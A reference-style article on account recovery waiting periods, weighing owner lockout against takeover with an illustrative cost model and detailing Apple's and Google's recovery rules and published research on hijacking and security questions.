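# Account recovery waiting periods and the tradeoff between lockout and takeover

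## Why account recovery needs a waiting period

Account recovery is how a person who lacks the normal login credentials regains an online account. People use it after forgetting a password, losing the phone that received their login codes, or finding that a thief has changed both the password and the phone linked to the account. The provider must then decide whether the claimant (whoever is asking for the account) is the owner or an impostor. Apple, Google and some other providers often delay that decision by imposing a waiting period of hours, days or weeks between the request and handing over control. During that time, someone who still has access to the account can cancel the request. Owners of AI agents, programs that act online on a person's behalf, face a similar problem when an outsider gains control of the agent.

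### Takeover and lockout

A provider can mishandle a recovery claim by giving the account to an impostor (a takeover) or by keeping the owner out (a lockout). A lockout may last a few days or be permanent, so even a successful waiting period briefly locks out every honest claimant.

Services commonly lock out owners and let in thieves because the evidence of ownership is poor. The owner has lost the things that used to prove ownership, leaving only circumstantial evidence, such as access to an old inbox, a familiar internet address or the month the account was created. Large services often turn these clues into a risk score. Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?*, describe the usual scheme, in which the service compares the claimant's browser and location with those of past logins. If they match, recovery goes ahead; if they differ somewhat,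 the claimant faces extra questions; if they look like an attack, the service may block the request. But an owner who has just lost a phone abroad and is using a hotel computer looks a lot like a thief.

Stricter recovery requirements therefore prevent some takeovers but cause more lockouts. Blessing, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of web authentication, call the tradeoff unavoidable because whatever makes recovery easier for the user also makes entry easier for the attacker. Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026), in *SoK*, a review of key recovery in financial systems, describe the same tradeoff in terms from distributed computing. Safety means no unauthorized party can trigger or exploit a recovery, and liveness means a legitimate claimant can complete one.

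Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, tested how websites handle account recovery. They opened accounts on 71 sites and switched on multi-factor authentication, which asks for something beyond the password, such as a code from a phone app. A week later they claimed to have lost the extra factor. They regained 37 accounts and lost 30, and four sites never answered. Since the researchers owned the accounts, the 30 losses were lockouts, though 13 of them followed the researchers' refusal to send identity papers or bank records. In 26 of the 37 successful recoveries, access to the account's email inbox was enough, so a thief who could read that inbox would probably have succeeded too. Some support teams argued that returning a barely used account could do no harm, while others argued that losing one could do no harm.

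### Silence as evidence

Three of those 71 sites instead waited 3 to 14 days before switching off the extra factor. During the wait, they sent repeated warnings to the account's email address so that the real owner could interrupt the process.

A waiting period lets the provider gather evidence that questions about the account's history cannot supply. The provider alerts every contact point it knows, and if the claimant is an impostor, the owner may see an alert and object. Google's *Why your account recovery request is delayed* says the purpose of the delay, which Google calls a security hold, is to give the owner time to deny the request and secure the account. If nobody objects, the provider treats that as evidence in the claimant's favour.

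If nobody objects during the waiting period, the claimant is more likely to be the account's owner, but how much more likely depends on how often owners notice and object to false claims. Suppose that of 1,000 claims, 900 come from owners and 100 from impostors. If 80 of the 100 owners under attack object within a week, 920 claims remain, 900 of them from owners, so the chance that a remaining claimant is the owner rises from 90% to about 98%. If only 10 object, 990 claims remain and the chance rises to about 91%.

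In *Asynchronous Authentication*, Mouallem and Eyal (2023) model a provider that exchanges messages with a user and an attacker and must decide which is which. Each credential may be held by the user, the attacker, both or neither. A procedure succeeds in a given situation only if it identifies the user whatever the attacker does and however long messages take to arrive. They prove that with no limit on message delay, back-and-forth exchanges add no security, because for every interactive procedure there is a simpler one that checks only which credentials each side can present and succeeds in at least the same situations. If an objection can take any length of time to arrive, a provider that has heard nothing by day seven can't tell whether the owner hasn't objected or the objection is still on its way.

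When message delay has a known limit, silence past that limit is informative. Mouallem and Eyal note that nobody will wait long enough for the user to get an email during a routine login or a small payment. Account recovery is rare enough that people sometimes will. But nothing guarantees that the owner will read an ordinary email or text message before the waiting period ends, so silence is some evidence, but not proof, that the owner doesn't object.

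People often don't act on security alerts. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2022) had volunteers create accounts for what seemed to be a study of mental rotation. A week later, they emailed 119 of them about a login that those people had not made. Within 48 hours, 26 (22%) had changed their password. Most of the others had seen the email. About 80% of all the study's participants saw their notification, and many of those who did nothing found it suspicious, didn't understand it or gave it little thought. The account had no value to them, and people would presumably do more to protect their main email account. Still, Blessing and colleagues report a similar figure from earlier research on password warnings, in which people changed their password only around a quarter of the time.

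Account owners can also respond to an alert incorrectly. Krebs on Security (2024) described how Adam Griffin took a call from a polite man posing as a Google representative, who said that a notification would soon let him regain his account from hackers. Griffin was attentive and had the right device in his hand, but when a Google prompt on his phone asked whether he was trying to recover his account, he clicked "yes".

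Some cryptographers have proposed "break-glass" schemes, which Blessing and colleagues review. Anyone who knows an account's email address can request access, and the system grants it automatically if no one who is logged in rejects the request in time. This works for an owner who has lost everything, but it works equally well for a nosy relative when the owner has died or is in hospital, or for someone who stole the owner's only phone. Blessing and colleagues doubt that such schemes could ever suit the general public. They do call a delay with notification "essential" where a friend can help restore an account, but warn that it depends heavily on the owner paying attention.

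### How long to wait: a cost model

The cost model below is an illustration made for this reference and has no published source. Its inputs are round guesses meant only to show how the quantities trade off against each other.

Let q be the share of claimants who are owners, among the claims that pass the provider's initial checks. Let c be the owner's cost per day of waiting, L the loss from a takeover, and r the daily rate at which an owner under attack notices and cancels. If r stays constant, an attack has a chance of e^(−r·d) of surviving a wait of d days. The expected cost per claim is then

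q·c·d + (1−q)·L·e^(−r·d)

The left-hand term is the price honest claimants pay for waiting, and it grows by the same amount every day. The right-hand term is the expected loss to impostors whom nobody stops, and it shrinks more slowly as the days go by. An extra day is worth imposing as long as it prevents more loss than it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives the break-even point:

best wait = (1/r)·ln[(1−q)·L·r/(q·c)], or zero if that is negative

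If q = 0.9, c = 20 dollars, L = 5,000 dollars and r = 0.5, waiting costs 18 dollars per claim per day (0.9 × 20). At first, it prevents losses at a rate of 250 dollars per claim per day (0.1 × 5,000 × 0.5). That benefit falls to 18 dollars a day after about 5.3 days, when the provider should end the wait. With a wait of this length, about 7% of attacks still succeed, and the total cost is about 131 dollars per claim, compared with 500 dollars with no wait.

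The result depends heavily on r, as the following figures show for the same q, c and L.

| Daily rate of noticing, r | Best wait | Attacks that still succeed | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 days | 7% | $131 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 days | 14% | $212 |
| 0.1 | 10.2 days | 36% | $364 |
| 0.05 | 6.6 days | 72% | $478 |
| 0.01 | none | 100% | $500 |

When owners become somewhat less attentive, the best response is to give them longer. But once r falls to 0.036, even the first moment of waiting does as much harm as good, and the best wait is zero. It is still zero at r = 0.01, because waiting doesn't help an owner who never sees the alerts, and it delays honest claimants. A provider with dead phone numbers on file for most owners would do better to fix the numbers than to lengthen the wait.

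The best wait also depends on q, the share of honest claimants. With r back at 0.5, the best wait is about 11 hours when q is 0.99, as for a claim from a familiar browser at a familiar address, and nearly 10 days when q is 0.5. This is a reason to vary the delay with the risk of the claim. Google says its holds last from a few hours to a number of days, depending on risk factors.

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of r for recovery alerts. Of the 77 key-recovery systems that Becerra Sanchez and colleagues compared, three had user studies and one had evidence from operational deployment. The 22% response in 48 hours that Markert and colleagues measured would correspond to an r of about 0.12, and so to a best wait of about 10 days, with 29% of attacks still succeeding. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Benko, Margolis and colleagues, 2014), a study of account hijacking at Google,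 is more hopeful. Among 5,000 hijacked accounts that their owners eventually got back, half of the owners had acted within 13 hours. That implies an r of almost 1.3 and a best wait of under three days, but it leaves out every owner who never got the account back, and an owner whose password has stopped working can tell that something is wrong without an email.

### Where the model fails

The constant r is probably the least realistic assumption. In the experiment by Markert and colleagues, about two-thirds of those who answered read the notification at once and most of the others within a few hours. Someone who has read and ignored a warning does not have the same chance of reacting to it every day afterward. If the 22% who reacted were all who ever would, no wait could save more than about 110 of the 500 dollars at stake, and any wait longer than about six days would cost more than it could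 save. Repeated alerts through different channels may prompt some of the people who ignored the first one to react, which is a good argument for the reminders that Amft and colleagues received.

The harm does not grow evenly over time either. Two days without a photo archive is a nuisance, but someone locked out of a work inbox for that long in the week of a deadline could lose a contract. When a thief already has the account, the owner suffers far more harm in the first hour than on the fifth day, so a slow recovery protects very little. Benko and colleagues found that hijackers spent about three minutes judging what an account was worth and, if it looked promising, another 15 to 20 minutes looking for ways to exploit it.

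Attackers also choose when to act, so the relevant r is the rate for owners at the time they are attacked, which can be much lower than the rate for owners in general. An impostor who knows that the wait lasts three days can file the request as the owner leaves for a week in the mountains. Or he can telephone the owner, as Griffin's caller did, and exploit the alert.

The remaining problem is cancellation, in which someone with existing access to the account stops a recovery request. It can be deliberate or automatic, as when Apple treats use of the owner's devices during the wait as a sign that the request is not genuine. In the model, only owners cancel requests, and they cancel only attacks. But a thief who has taken over an account also has existing access. In abusive cancellation, someone other than the owner uses that access to stop the owner's recovery request. The owner files a claim,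 the alerts go out, the thief clicks "this wasn't me", and the wait starts over. The thief may be the only person who receives the alerts, since hijackers often replace the recovery phone number and email address with their own. Then d has no upper limit, so neither does the term q·c·d.

To the provider, an owner trying to recover a stolen account looks the same as a thief trying to take one over, because in both cases someone outside the account asks for access and someone inside objects. If the person inside can always block the recovery, a thief who gets in can stay in, but if the claimant can override the objection, the waiting period no longer protects the owner from impostors. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues treat who can approve a recovery and who can block it as a basic question about any recovery system. They find that the handling of cancellations and disputes is uneven across the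 blockchain wallets that allow a change of owner.

A longer wait cannot settle such a dispute, but the provider can freeze the account. A freeze prevents anyone from using the account to send messages, spend money or change recovery details, and it gives nobody control of the account. Freezing an account requires less evidence than handing it over, because a mistaken freeze deprives the owner of the account for some days, while a mistaken handover can cause a loss of L and the provider may not be able to undo it. A report far too weak to justify a handover can therefore justify a freeze, but the provider still needs some evidence because an impostor can file false reports out of malice.

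## Apple's account recovery wait

Anyone already signed in to an Apple account can keep using it while a recovery request is pending, and Apple treats that use as a reason to cancel the request. This protects owners who never read their alerts, but it can lock out an owner who has forgotten about an old tablet that is still signed in.

### Routes that avoid the wait

Apple's *If you forgot your password and can’t sign in* lists several faster ways back into an account. The quickest needs a trusted device, which Apple defines as an iPhone, iPad, Apple Watch, Vision Pro or Mac that the owner has already signed in to with two-factor authentication. The owner opens the device's settings, enters its passcode and picks a new account password.

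Someone without a trusted device may still be able to reset the password. Apple may send a code to the trusted phone number (the number registered for login codes) or to the account's email address, or ask for the security code of the credit card on file. A recovery contact, someone the owner named in advance, can also supply a code. According to Apple's Platform Security guide, the owner can reset the password immediately with a previously used passcode and a text-message code.

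Honest owners can fail these checks. A poster on Apple's user forum confirmed an email address and a phone number, and Apple then asked for the login password of a laptop from three years earlier (*How to resolve the Apple Account recovery issue and regain access?*). The poster bought a new laptop every year and couldn't answer. More than three weeks later, the account was still locked.

Apple advises anyone who expects to get a device or phone number back within a few days to wait, because that will be faster than account recovery. A replacement SIM card with the old number may be enough. According to *Account Recovery thoroughly explained*, a guide by a user on the same forum, the card can go into almost any working mobile phone, Apple or not, to receive the code. Apple turns off the standard recovery process for anyone who has set up a recovery key.

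### From the request to a new password

An owner who has run out of faster options can request account recovery on Apple's password-reset website or in the Apple Support app, which also works on a borrowed device. According to the forum guide, the claimant on the website enters the account's email address and then the full trusted phone number. The site shows only the last two digits of that number, so the claimant must remember the rest but doesn't need to still have the number.

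The site then offers the faster routes again. If the claimant declines them and accepts a warning about the longer wait, Apple asks for the codes it sends to the trusted number and the account's email address, along with the payment card details. The claimant can skip whatever they no longer have. Anyone who has lost the trusted number must give a new one and enter a code sent to it. Apple turns away claimants who can't confirm any of the required information.

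Within 72 hours, Apple emails claimants who have to wait, confirming the request and giving a date and time when they can expect to regain access. This comes from Apple's recovery article, as another user copied it for Shannen012 (2025) in *Will Apple call or text my number for account recovery?*. The email goes to the account's own address, and a poster in *How long is the wait time for Apple Account recovery?* (2025) wondered why Apple would send it to an inbox the claimant couldn't open. One good reason is that it alerts the real owner if the claimant is an impostor. According to *How To Recover a Lost Apple or Google Account Password*, from AARP, the American organisation for older people, the email may show where the request came from, the device used and the contact phone number. A claimant who can't read the email can look up the date on Apple's website.

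When the date arrives, Apple sends a text or makes an automated call with instructions. The claimant returns to the website, enters a six-digit code sent to the same phone and chooses a new password. If no message comes, the claimant can go to Apple's recovery page once the date has passed.

The final code is weak evidence of ownership because it shows only that whoever finishes the process controls the phone number given at the start, and an impostor could have given their own number. The security of the process therefore depends on the evidence the claimant gave at the start and on the chance that someone cancels the request during the wait.

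### How long the wait lasts

Apple says that recovery could take "several days or more" and that contacting the company can't speed it up. The length of the wait depends on what the claimant can prove. For example, the forum guide says that a claimant who confirms both the trusted number and the payment card will wait less time than one who can confirm only an email address. In the cost model above, stronger evidence also raises the share of honest claimants and shortens the best wait.

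Extra verification can therefore help, although Apple doesn't promise that it will. In a version of the recovery article that a user copied in 2024, Apple said that a code sent to the primary email address might speed up recovery or allow an immediate reset, and that credit-card details might shorten the wait. AARP repeats both points. This evidence seems to help only during the request, since the forum guide says that nothing can shorten the wait once Apple has set a date. If support staff have no power to change the date, an impostor can't persuade them to move it forward. In 2012, attackers got into a journalist's account by persuading Apple's telephone support to reset it.

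Apple publishes no typical length for the wait, so the only figures come from users. In *Apple ID recovery shows 6-day timer and no SMS received* (2026), an iPhone owner reported in January that a timer of about 24 hours had changed to six days. Someone who had been through the process replied that other accounts might show 3 days or 27. *Lost account access* describes a request made on 16 April 2026 that received a contact date of 26 April, ten days later. In *Using devices while waiting for appleID reset* (2023), a family that had access to the account's email and phone number but not the card's security code had to wait 13 days. The longest wait among these reports was 30 days, in *Why is it necessary to wait 30 days* (2020), where a grandson had broken his phone and forgotten his password, and had no other device.

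These anecdotes come mostly from people frustrated or worried enough to post, so they can't be used to estimate the average wait. But they show how easily people misread the first timer. In *Long wait for reset of Apple ID Password*, the child of a 79-year-old woman waited the three days Apple had announced, then learned that 27 more remained. According to a reply in the 2025 thread about wait times, Apple usually spends the first 24 to 72 hours only evaluating the claimant's information, and the countdown to the password reset starts afterwards.

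Apple does not appear to publish how it decides the length of the wait, the share of claimants who get their accounts back, or the number of requests it cancels. The Platform Security guide covers recovery in a short paragraph and refers readers to the support article. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a 27-day wait stops more impostors than a six-day wait, or how many of the cancelled requests came from owners.

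### What cancels a request

Apple's current instructions separate the device on which the claimant started the request from every other device signed in to the account.

| During the wait | Apple's rule |
|---|---|
| The claimant started on a device running at least iOS 17, iPadOS 17 or macOS 27 | That device can stay in use |
| The claimant started on the web | Turn off all Apple devices |
| The claimant remembers the password and signs in | The request ends |
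| The claimant changes the password on a signed-in device | The request ends |
| A signed-in device shows activity | The request ends |

The first two rows overlap. Apple suggests opening the password-reset website in Safari on a recent iPhone or Mac, and a claimant who does so has started both on a recent device and on the web. In *How long does it take to recover an Apple Account?*, another user copied an earlier version of the rules for xtremetracy (2025), and that version separated the two cases more clearly. A claimant who started in the device's settings or the Support app could keep using the device, while one who started in a browser was told to avoid using it and turn it off if possible. Starting in the settings or the app still looks safer for someone who needs a phone during the wait.

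Apple doesn't define "activity". Reading the news on a signed-in tablet presumably counts, but Apple doesn't say whether a locked, unattended tablet that fetches mail does. It tells owners to turn off any signed-in device they can't use, which is sensible given this uncertainty.

Less evidence supports the claim that a repeated request cancels the first. The user who answered xtremetracy said that it does, but this isn't in the rules copied below that answer or in Apple's current article. AppleInsider's *Apple will cancel iCloud account recovery if user spams requests* reported that repeated failed attempts to reset the password could end the process, but the Apple text it quoted warned only against using certain devices. A claimant loses nothing by checking the status on the website instead of filing again.

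The real owner can also cancel a stranger's request through a link in the alert email, but the link has failed for at least some people. In August 2023, the poster in *Cancel suspicious Account Recovery* (2023) learned of a request from a faraway place and that Apple would contact an unknown phone number on 11 September. The link led to an error saying that Apple could not verify the account. Perhaps Apple had already cancelled the request because the owner was signed in, but the owner couldn't tell that from the error and remained worried. An owner who is still signed in on a device can change the password there, which Apple says will cancel the request.

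### Why Apple counts device use as an objection

People request recovery because they can't get into their accounts. If a device signed in to the account is in use, either the claimant has regained access and no longer needs recovery, or the claimant is an impostor and the owner is still using the account. Apple can cancel the request without determining which is true. The forum guide gives the first explanation, that someone with a working trusted device had no reason to start recovery.

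The second matters more for security because it works even if the owner is inattentive. Most people in the experiment by Markert and colleagues did nothing about a warning, but under Apple's rule such an owner will still stop a false claim by picking up their phone. If an owner's devices show activity once a day on average, r in the cost model is 1, so about 5% of false claims would survive a three-day wait and about one in 22,000 would survive ten days. A constant rate is also a more reasonable assumption for phone use, which is habitual, than for reactions to warnings.

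It is also harder for an impostor to persuade an owner to stop using a phone than to press one button. Adam Griffin's caller needed only one click from him, but to defeat Apple's rule, the caller would have had to persuade Griffin to keep all his Apple devices switched off for days. This isn't impossible, especially as Apple itself gives that instruction to people recovering an account, but the wait gives the victim far more time to become suspicious.

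Owners with no active device get much less from the rule. Someone who is in hospital, or who has moved to an Android phone but left ten years of photographs in iCloud, may produce no activity at all. The wait then protects them only if someone reads an email. A wait of several weeks makes most sense for these owners.

### Forgotten tablets and stolen devices

The rule works badly when the person using the device doesn't mean to object to the recovery request. An owner may have given an old iPad to a child or parent without signing out. If that relative reads a recipe on it, Apple cancels the request even though the real owner made it.

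Several forum users say their promised date passed without a call. RunnerGirl13pnt1 (2025), in *No response to account recovery request by expected date*, expected to hear on 12 November and had heard nothing two days later. Another member suspected that device use had cancelled the request. The poster in *How can I recover an old Apple Account* (2025) was given a date twice but received no call either time, and someone who replied also pointed to device use. The person whose date was 26 April 2026 also reported no call, text or email. None of these threads establishes the cause. If the requests were cancelled automatically, Apple had not made this clear to the claimants.

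A longer wait also makes an accidental cancellation more likely. If someone in the household picks up the forgotten tablet once a week on average, at random times, the chance that nobody touches it is about 42% over six days, 24% over ten days and 2% over 27 days. Claimants with little evidence get longer waits, so the owners who have lost the most are the most likely to have their requests cancelled by accident.

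A thief with a signed-in device can also cancel the owner's recovery request without seeing the alert or clicking a link. Simply using the device cancels the request, and would cancel the next one too. Apple notes that, depending on the type of device, the thief may also be able to use it to change the password, receive login codes and edit personal information. AARP describes an optional iPhone setting, Stolen Device Protection, that can delay a password change by an hour. This may give the owner time to act, but Apple doesn't say that it stops a thief's ordinary use of the phone from cancelling a recovery request.

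The owner may still be able to reset the password without the wait if they have another trusted device or their trusted phone number still works. The worst case is when a thief takes the owner's only iPhone and that phone also holds the only trusted number. The mobile operator may then be more useful than Apple, since a replacement SIM card can restore the number within days or even hours.

### A broken phone and an old tablet

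In this invented example, the recovery wait is ten days, like the one reported in April 2026. Ines drops her iPhone into a river. She changed her phone number in the spring and never told Apple, so she can't receive codes sent to the old one. She buys a new iPhone but has forgotten her account password. Her father reads the newspaper on her old iPad, which is still signed in to her account, but Ines has forgotten that it was ever hers.

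On day 0, Ines starts recovery in the new iPhone's settings. She remembers her old phone number, gives her new one and confirms a code sent to her email address. She skips the payment card step because her card has expired. She can keep using the new phone.

**Day 2.** Apple emails her to say that she can expect to regain access on day 10.

**Day 4.** Her father opens the iPad. Apple registers activity on a signed-in device and cancels the request. Ines doesn't find out.

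On day 10, no text arrives. She goes to the recovery page, can't reset her password and files a second request, which has another ten-day wait.

On day 13, Ines's father mentions that the iPad keeps showing her photographs. If he knows its passcode, Ines can change her account password on it that afternoon. If neither of them knows the passcode, she should turn the iPad off. If he had used it since day 10, she would have to file a third request and wait until day 23.

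If Ines had thought of the iPad on day 0, she could have got back into her account within minutes, or on day 10 if nobody knew the passcode.

Now suppose a burglar took the iPad and knows its passcode. Ines can't turn the iPad off, and every request she files ends when the burglar next uses it. Apple receives much the same signals as before, with a claim from a new iPhone and activity on an old iPad. It would receive the same signals if an impostor had filed the claim while Ines was reading on the iPad.

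| Who files the request | Who uses the iPad | Effect of cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor | Ines | Prevents a takeover |
| Ines | Her father | Prolongs a lockout |
| Ines | A burglar | Leaves the burglar in control |

Apple could probably tell some of these cases apart with more evidence, such as whether the person holding the iPad can pass a face scan that Ines set up before the dispute. But her father and the burglar would both fail that test, and an older iPad may have no face scanner.

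## Google's risk-based delays and the research on recovery attacks

Google decides claim by claim whether and how long someone must wait to recover an account. An ordinary-looking claim can succeed at once, while an unusual one leads to a security hold. Apple's waits vary too, but Google publishes the range of its delays, and outside researchers have tested how its requirements change when a claimant looks suspicious. Google staff have also published figures on hijacked accounts and recovery, though most are more than ten years old.

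### How the security hold works

The hold begins after the claimant has gone through Google's recovery steps. Google alerts the owner through the recovery phone number, the recovery email address and other details on file, and the owner can deny the request. According to Google's *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed*, the hold lasts between 6 hours and 30 days.

Google names only one risk factor, 2-Step Verification (its term for multi-factor authentication), which can lengthen the hold. Google doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that people who turn it on have more to lose. In the cost model above, with r at 0.5, doubling the loss from a takeover adds about 1.4 days to the best wait. But people who use 2-Step Verification are also the ones who can lock themselves out by losing a phone.

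When the hold ends, Google decides whether the claimant is the owner and, if so, emails a password reset link that works for seven days. A claimant could wait a month without any objection and still be refused access. Someone who finds better evidence during the hold, such as an old laptop that is still signed in, can go through the recovery steps again. Google says this may speed up the recovery or improve its chances.

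Google also cancels the request if someone logs in during the hold. This works much like Apple's rule, but people log in far less often than they use their devices. Many stay signed in to Gmail for months, and Google doesn't say whether opening the app on a signed-in phone counts. If an owner logs in afresh once every 60 days on average, the chance that a login interrupts a false claim is about 39% over a 30-day hold but 0.4% over a 6-hour one, so during a short hold the owner relies almost entirely on the alerts.

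A thief who has changed the password can log in, but the owner can't. Google doesn't say whether a login from a device the owner has never used would cancel the owner's recovery request.

### When Google refuses instead of waiting

Büttner and colleagues tested Google's recovery process on four accounts of their own between October 2021 and March 2022. They tried both a browser that had signed in before and a private window with no stored cookies, and they changed the internet address with a VPN, which routes traffic through another location. They repeated this for every single-factor setup and eight multi-factor setups.

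One of these setups, an account that used text-message codes as its second factor and had no recovery email address or phone number, produced a delay. The researchers acted as if they couldn't open the account's inbox. Using a familiar browser, they entered a code sent to the phone, gave a new email address and received a reset link there 48 hours later. In the meantime, Google notified the owner, who could have stopped the process. When the researchers tried from an unfamiliar browser, with the same phone and still without the inbox, Google refused the claim.

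In these tests, Google offered a wait to claimants who had good evidence but lacked one piece of it. It refused the others, including the most suspicious. The cost model leaves out refusals because, in it, every claim that nobody cancels ends in a handover. For an owner who has lost a laptop and phone together, a refusal is much worse than a 30-day hold. Google may have changed its rules since 2022, but it still advises people to recover their accounts from a device they have used before.

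Smaller changes in risk led to smaller changes in the process. When the claimant used an unfamiliar browser, Google first asked for an old password, though skipping the question did not change the next steps. If the owner's phone was still signed in, Google normally showed a "Yes, it's me" button on it. When both the browser and the address were unfamiliar, the owner also had to choose from three two-digit numbers the one shown on the claimant's screen. This should stop someone from carelessly approving a stranger's request. It would probably not have protected Adam Griffin, since the caller could have read him the number.

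The process also changed from day to day. The researchers found that a procedure could work after 48 hours and later fail with the same account, browser and address. Google must have been using signals they hadn't tested. An owner can't know in advance whether a claim will lead to a wait or a refusal.

In a note to security researchers, Google defends its lighter checks for familiar browsers and addresses. Hijackers try to lock owners out as soon as they get in, so owners need a fast way back. Google therefore sometimes accepts "a misstep or two" from someone who is probably the owner. It concentrates on stopping automated attacks and finds it harder to detect hijackers who know the victim or can use the victim's devices. A former partner who still has the family laptop, for example, may get the same lenient treatment as the owner. Google says only Advanced Protection, a stricter optional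 programme, can reliably stop a targeted attack.

### One wait for everyone or a wait set by risk

The cost model can show what a provider gains by varying the wait. As before, waiting costs an owner 20 dollars a day, a takeover costs 5,000 dollars and r is 0.5. Suppose there are 1,000 claims. Of the 800 from familiar browsers, 8 are from impostors, and of the 200 from unfamiliar browsers, 100 are.

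| | Best single wait | Best waits by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait from a familiar browser | 5.4 days | 11 hours |
| Wait from an unfamiliar browser | 5.4 days | 9.7 days |
| Average wait for owners | 5.4 days | 1.5 days |
| Takeovers per 1,000 claims | 7 | 7 |
| Cost per claim | $133 | $62 |

Both policies let through about seven impostors, but most owners wait far less under the risk-based one because they use a familiar browser and regain access within half a day. The 100 owners with unfamiliar browsers each wait four days longer than they would under the other policy.

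The advantage disappears if enough impostors can pass for familiar. They might steal the owner's browser cookies, borrow a computer in the owner's home or, where the provider relies on location, connect through a server in the owner's city. An impostor who does this faces an 11-hour wait and succeeds 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% under the 9.7-day wait for unfamiliar browsers. If about 18 of the 100 impostors with unfamiliar browsers managed it, the additional takeovers would cancel out the saving. Under the single wait, passing for familiar would not help them. The provider could lengthen the short wait, but owners would lose some of the benefit.

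A fixed wait is also easier to understand, and Google uses one for people who are already signed in. Google may ask them for further proof before sensitive actions such as changing the password, turning on 2-Step Verification or downloading the account's data. They can use a phone or security key linked to the account for at least seven days. Someone who can't provide proof may have to wait seven days, after which Google allows the action without it. They can keep using the account normally in the meantime. A thief can plan around a published seven-day limit, but so can the owner, who couldn't plan around a hold of anywhere between 6 hours and 30 days.

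### Seven days in which the old recovery details may still work

When a hijacker replaces the recovery phone number and email address, Google partly protects the owner by continuing to recognise the old details for a week. Google's *Set up recovery options* says that after a change, Google "may send codes to your previous info for 7 days". Lister, in *Gmail Hacked?*, reported that the old email address or phone number still works for seven days, citing Google's confirmation to Forbes. Google's "may" is the safer guide, since Google could refuse to send the codes.

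The grace period helps only owners who set up recovery details before the attack. Lister also notes that Google shows no countdown, so an owner who doesn't know when the hijacker made the change can't tell how much time is left.

Google says a new recovery phone number can take up to seven days to take effect, although a trusted passkey or security key may shorten the wait. A new recovery contact also can't be used for a week. Together with the rule on sensitive actions, these delays give the owner a temporary advantage over a hijacker.

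| Evidence | During the first seven days | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's old phone number | Google may still send codes to it | Google makes no such promise |
| The hijacker's new phone number | May not count yet | Counts |
| The hijacker's newly signed-in phone | Too new to approve sensitive actions | Old enough to approve them |

Suppose a hijacker changes all of an account's login and recovery details on the day the owner leaves for a ten-day holiday. By the time the owner returns, the old phone number may no longer help recover the account, and Google may treat the hijacker's phone as good evidence of ownership. If the owner files a claim and Google imposes a security hold, the hijacker may receive the alerts. The owner would be in a much better position if they noticed the changes on the second day.

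The grace period can also help a thief. If the thief got in through the owner's recovery inbox, the owner will want to replace that inbox immediately after regaining the account, but Google may keep sending codes to the old one for another week. Lister suggests that security is one reason Google doesn't make the period longer, though Google hasn't officially explained the limit.

When Google detects a suspicious sign-in method, it disables the method, warns the owner and deletes the method if nobody confirms it within 30 days. An owner who never reads this warning is safe, whereas one who never reads the warning during a security hold may lose the account. If the suspicious method was actually the owner's, they lose only that method, which is usually easy to add again.

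### How hijackers locked owners out in 2011 and 2012

*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, by Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, used 14 Google datasets from 2011 to 2014 to study manual hijacking, in which a person takes over an account and looks through it for ways to make money. The study excluded attackers who knew the victim or had physical access to the victim's devices. Google saw about nine cases a day per million active users. The data reflect Google's systems and the criminals of that time, so they are not a guide to today's rates.

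Most of these hijackers didn't need account recovery to get in, so a delay on recovery claims wouldn't have stopped them. The researchers found that they mainly used phishing, which tricks people into giving away their passwords through fake messages and login pages. To see how fast the hijackers worked, the researchers entered 200 fake sets of login details into phishing pages. Hijackers tried to log in to 20% of those accounts within 30 minutes and half of them within seven hours.

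Once inside an account, a hijacker benefited from delaying the owner's recovery. In a common scam, the hijacker wrote to the victim's contacts, claiming to have been robbed abroad and to need money. This took at least two rounds of emails, so the hijacker needed the account for a day or two. Locking out the owner kept the owner from warning people, but it also alerted the owner and gave Google a clear sign of abuse. Some hijackers therefore left the password unchanged and hid their messages with email filters, or moved the conversation to a lookalike address.

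The researchers compared 600 hijacked accounts from October 2011 with 575 from November 2012. In 2011, hijackers changed the recovery options in 60% of cases, and deleted the owner's emails en masse in 46% of the cases where they also changed the password. In 2012, those figures were 21% and 1.6%. In between, Google had begun letting owners restore deleted emails, contacts and settings. The researchers credit this change for the declines, which is reasonable, although comparing two samples can't rule out other causes.

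In 2012, some hijackers tried turning on two-factor login with their own phones, so that the owner would need a code only the hijacker could receive. The researchers say the hijackers soon gave up because it didn't work. Google's current seven-day restriction on turning on 2-Step Verification addresses the same trick.

### How often recovery succeeded

Bursztein and colleagues also examined the recovery claims made in February 2013. Claimants succeeded 81% of the time with a code sent by text message, 75% with a secondary email address, and 14% with the fallback methods (security questions, other knowledge tests and manual review).

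Email recovery failed mainly because people had mistyped the address during setup or had stopped using it. About 5% of the emails bounced. The researchers also estimated that email providers had made 7% of secondary addresses available again after their owners gave them up, so a stranger could register one and receive the owner's reset link. Google stopped offering email recovery when it saw signs that this had happened.

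The 14% success rate for fallback methods doesn't show what share of owners were locked out. Some of the failed claimants were presumably impostors, whom Google was right to refuse, and the published figures don't separate them from owners. Google also didn't assign people to methods at random. It offered fallback methods to people with no other recovery option, who may have been harder to verify by any method. The comparison still gives owners a good reason to keep a working phone number on file.

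### Security questions

*Secrets, lies, and account recovery* (Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues, 2015) reported that security questions were easy to guess and easy to forget. The Google researchers analysed hundreds of millions of questions and answers, along with millions of recovery attempts. They measured how easy the answers were to guess by calculating how often an attacker would succeed by trying the most common ones.

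Bursztein and Caron (2015) reported some of the results for Google's readers in *New Research*. A single guess, "pizza", would match 19.7% of English-speaking users' answers about their favourite food. With ten guesses, an attacker would correctly guess the birthplace of 39% of Korean-speaking users. The answers to harder questions were difficult to remember. Only 22% of people could recall their library card number and 9% their frequent flyer number. Overall, 40% of English-speaking users in the United States couldn't recall their answers when they needed them.

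In a survey by Bonneau and colleagues, 37% of users who admitted giving false answers to security questions said they did so to make the answers harder to guess. (Google's blog post wrongly gave the figure as 37% of all people.) The tactic backfired because many people chose the same false answers.

Asking two questions stops more impostors than asking one, but it also locks out more owners. Bursztein and Caron calculated this effect for city of birth and father's middle name, though Google never asked users both questions. The last column of the table below applies their rates to the 900 owners and 100 impostors from the example of silence as evidence.

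| Question | Owners who recall | Attackers who succeed in ten guesses | Who gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
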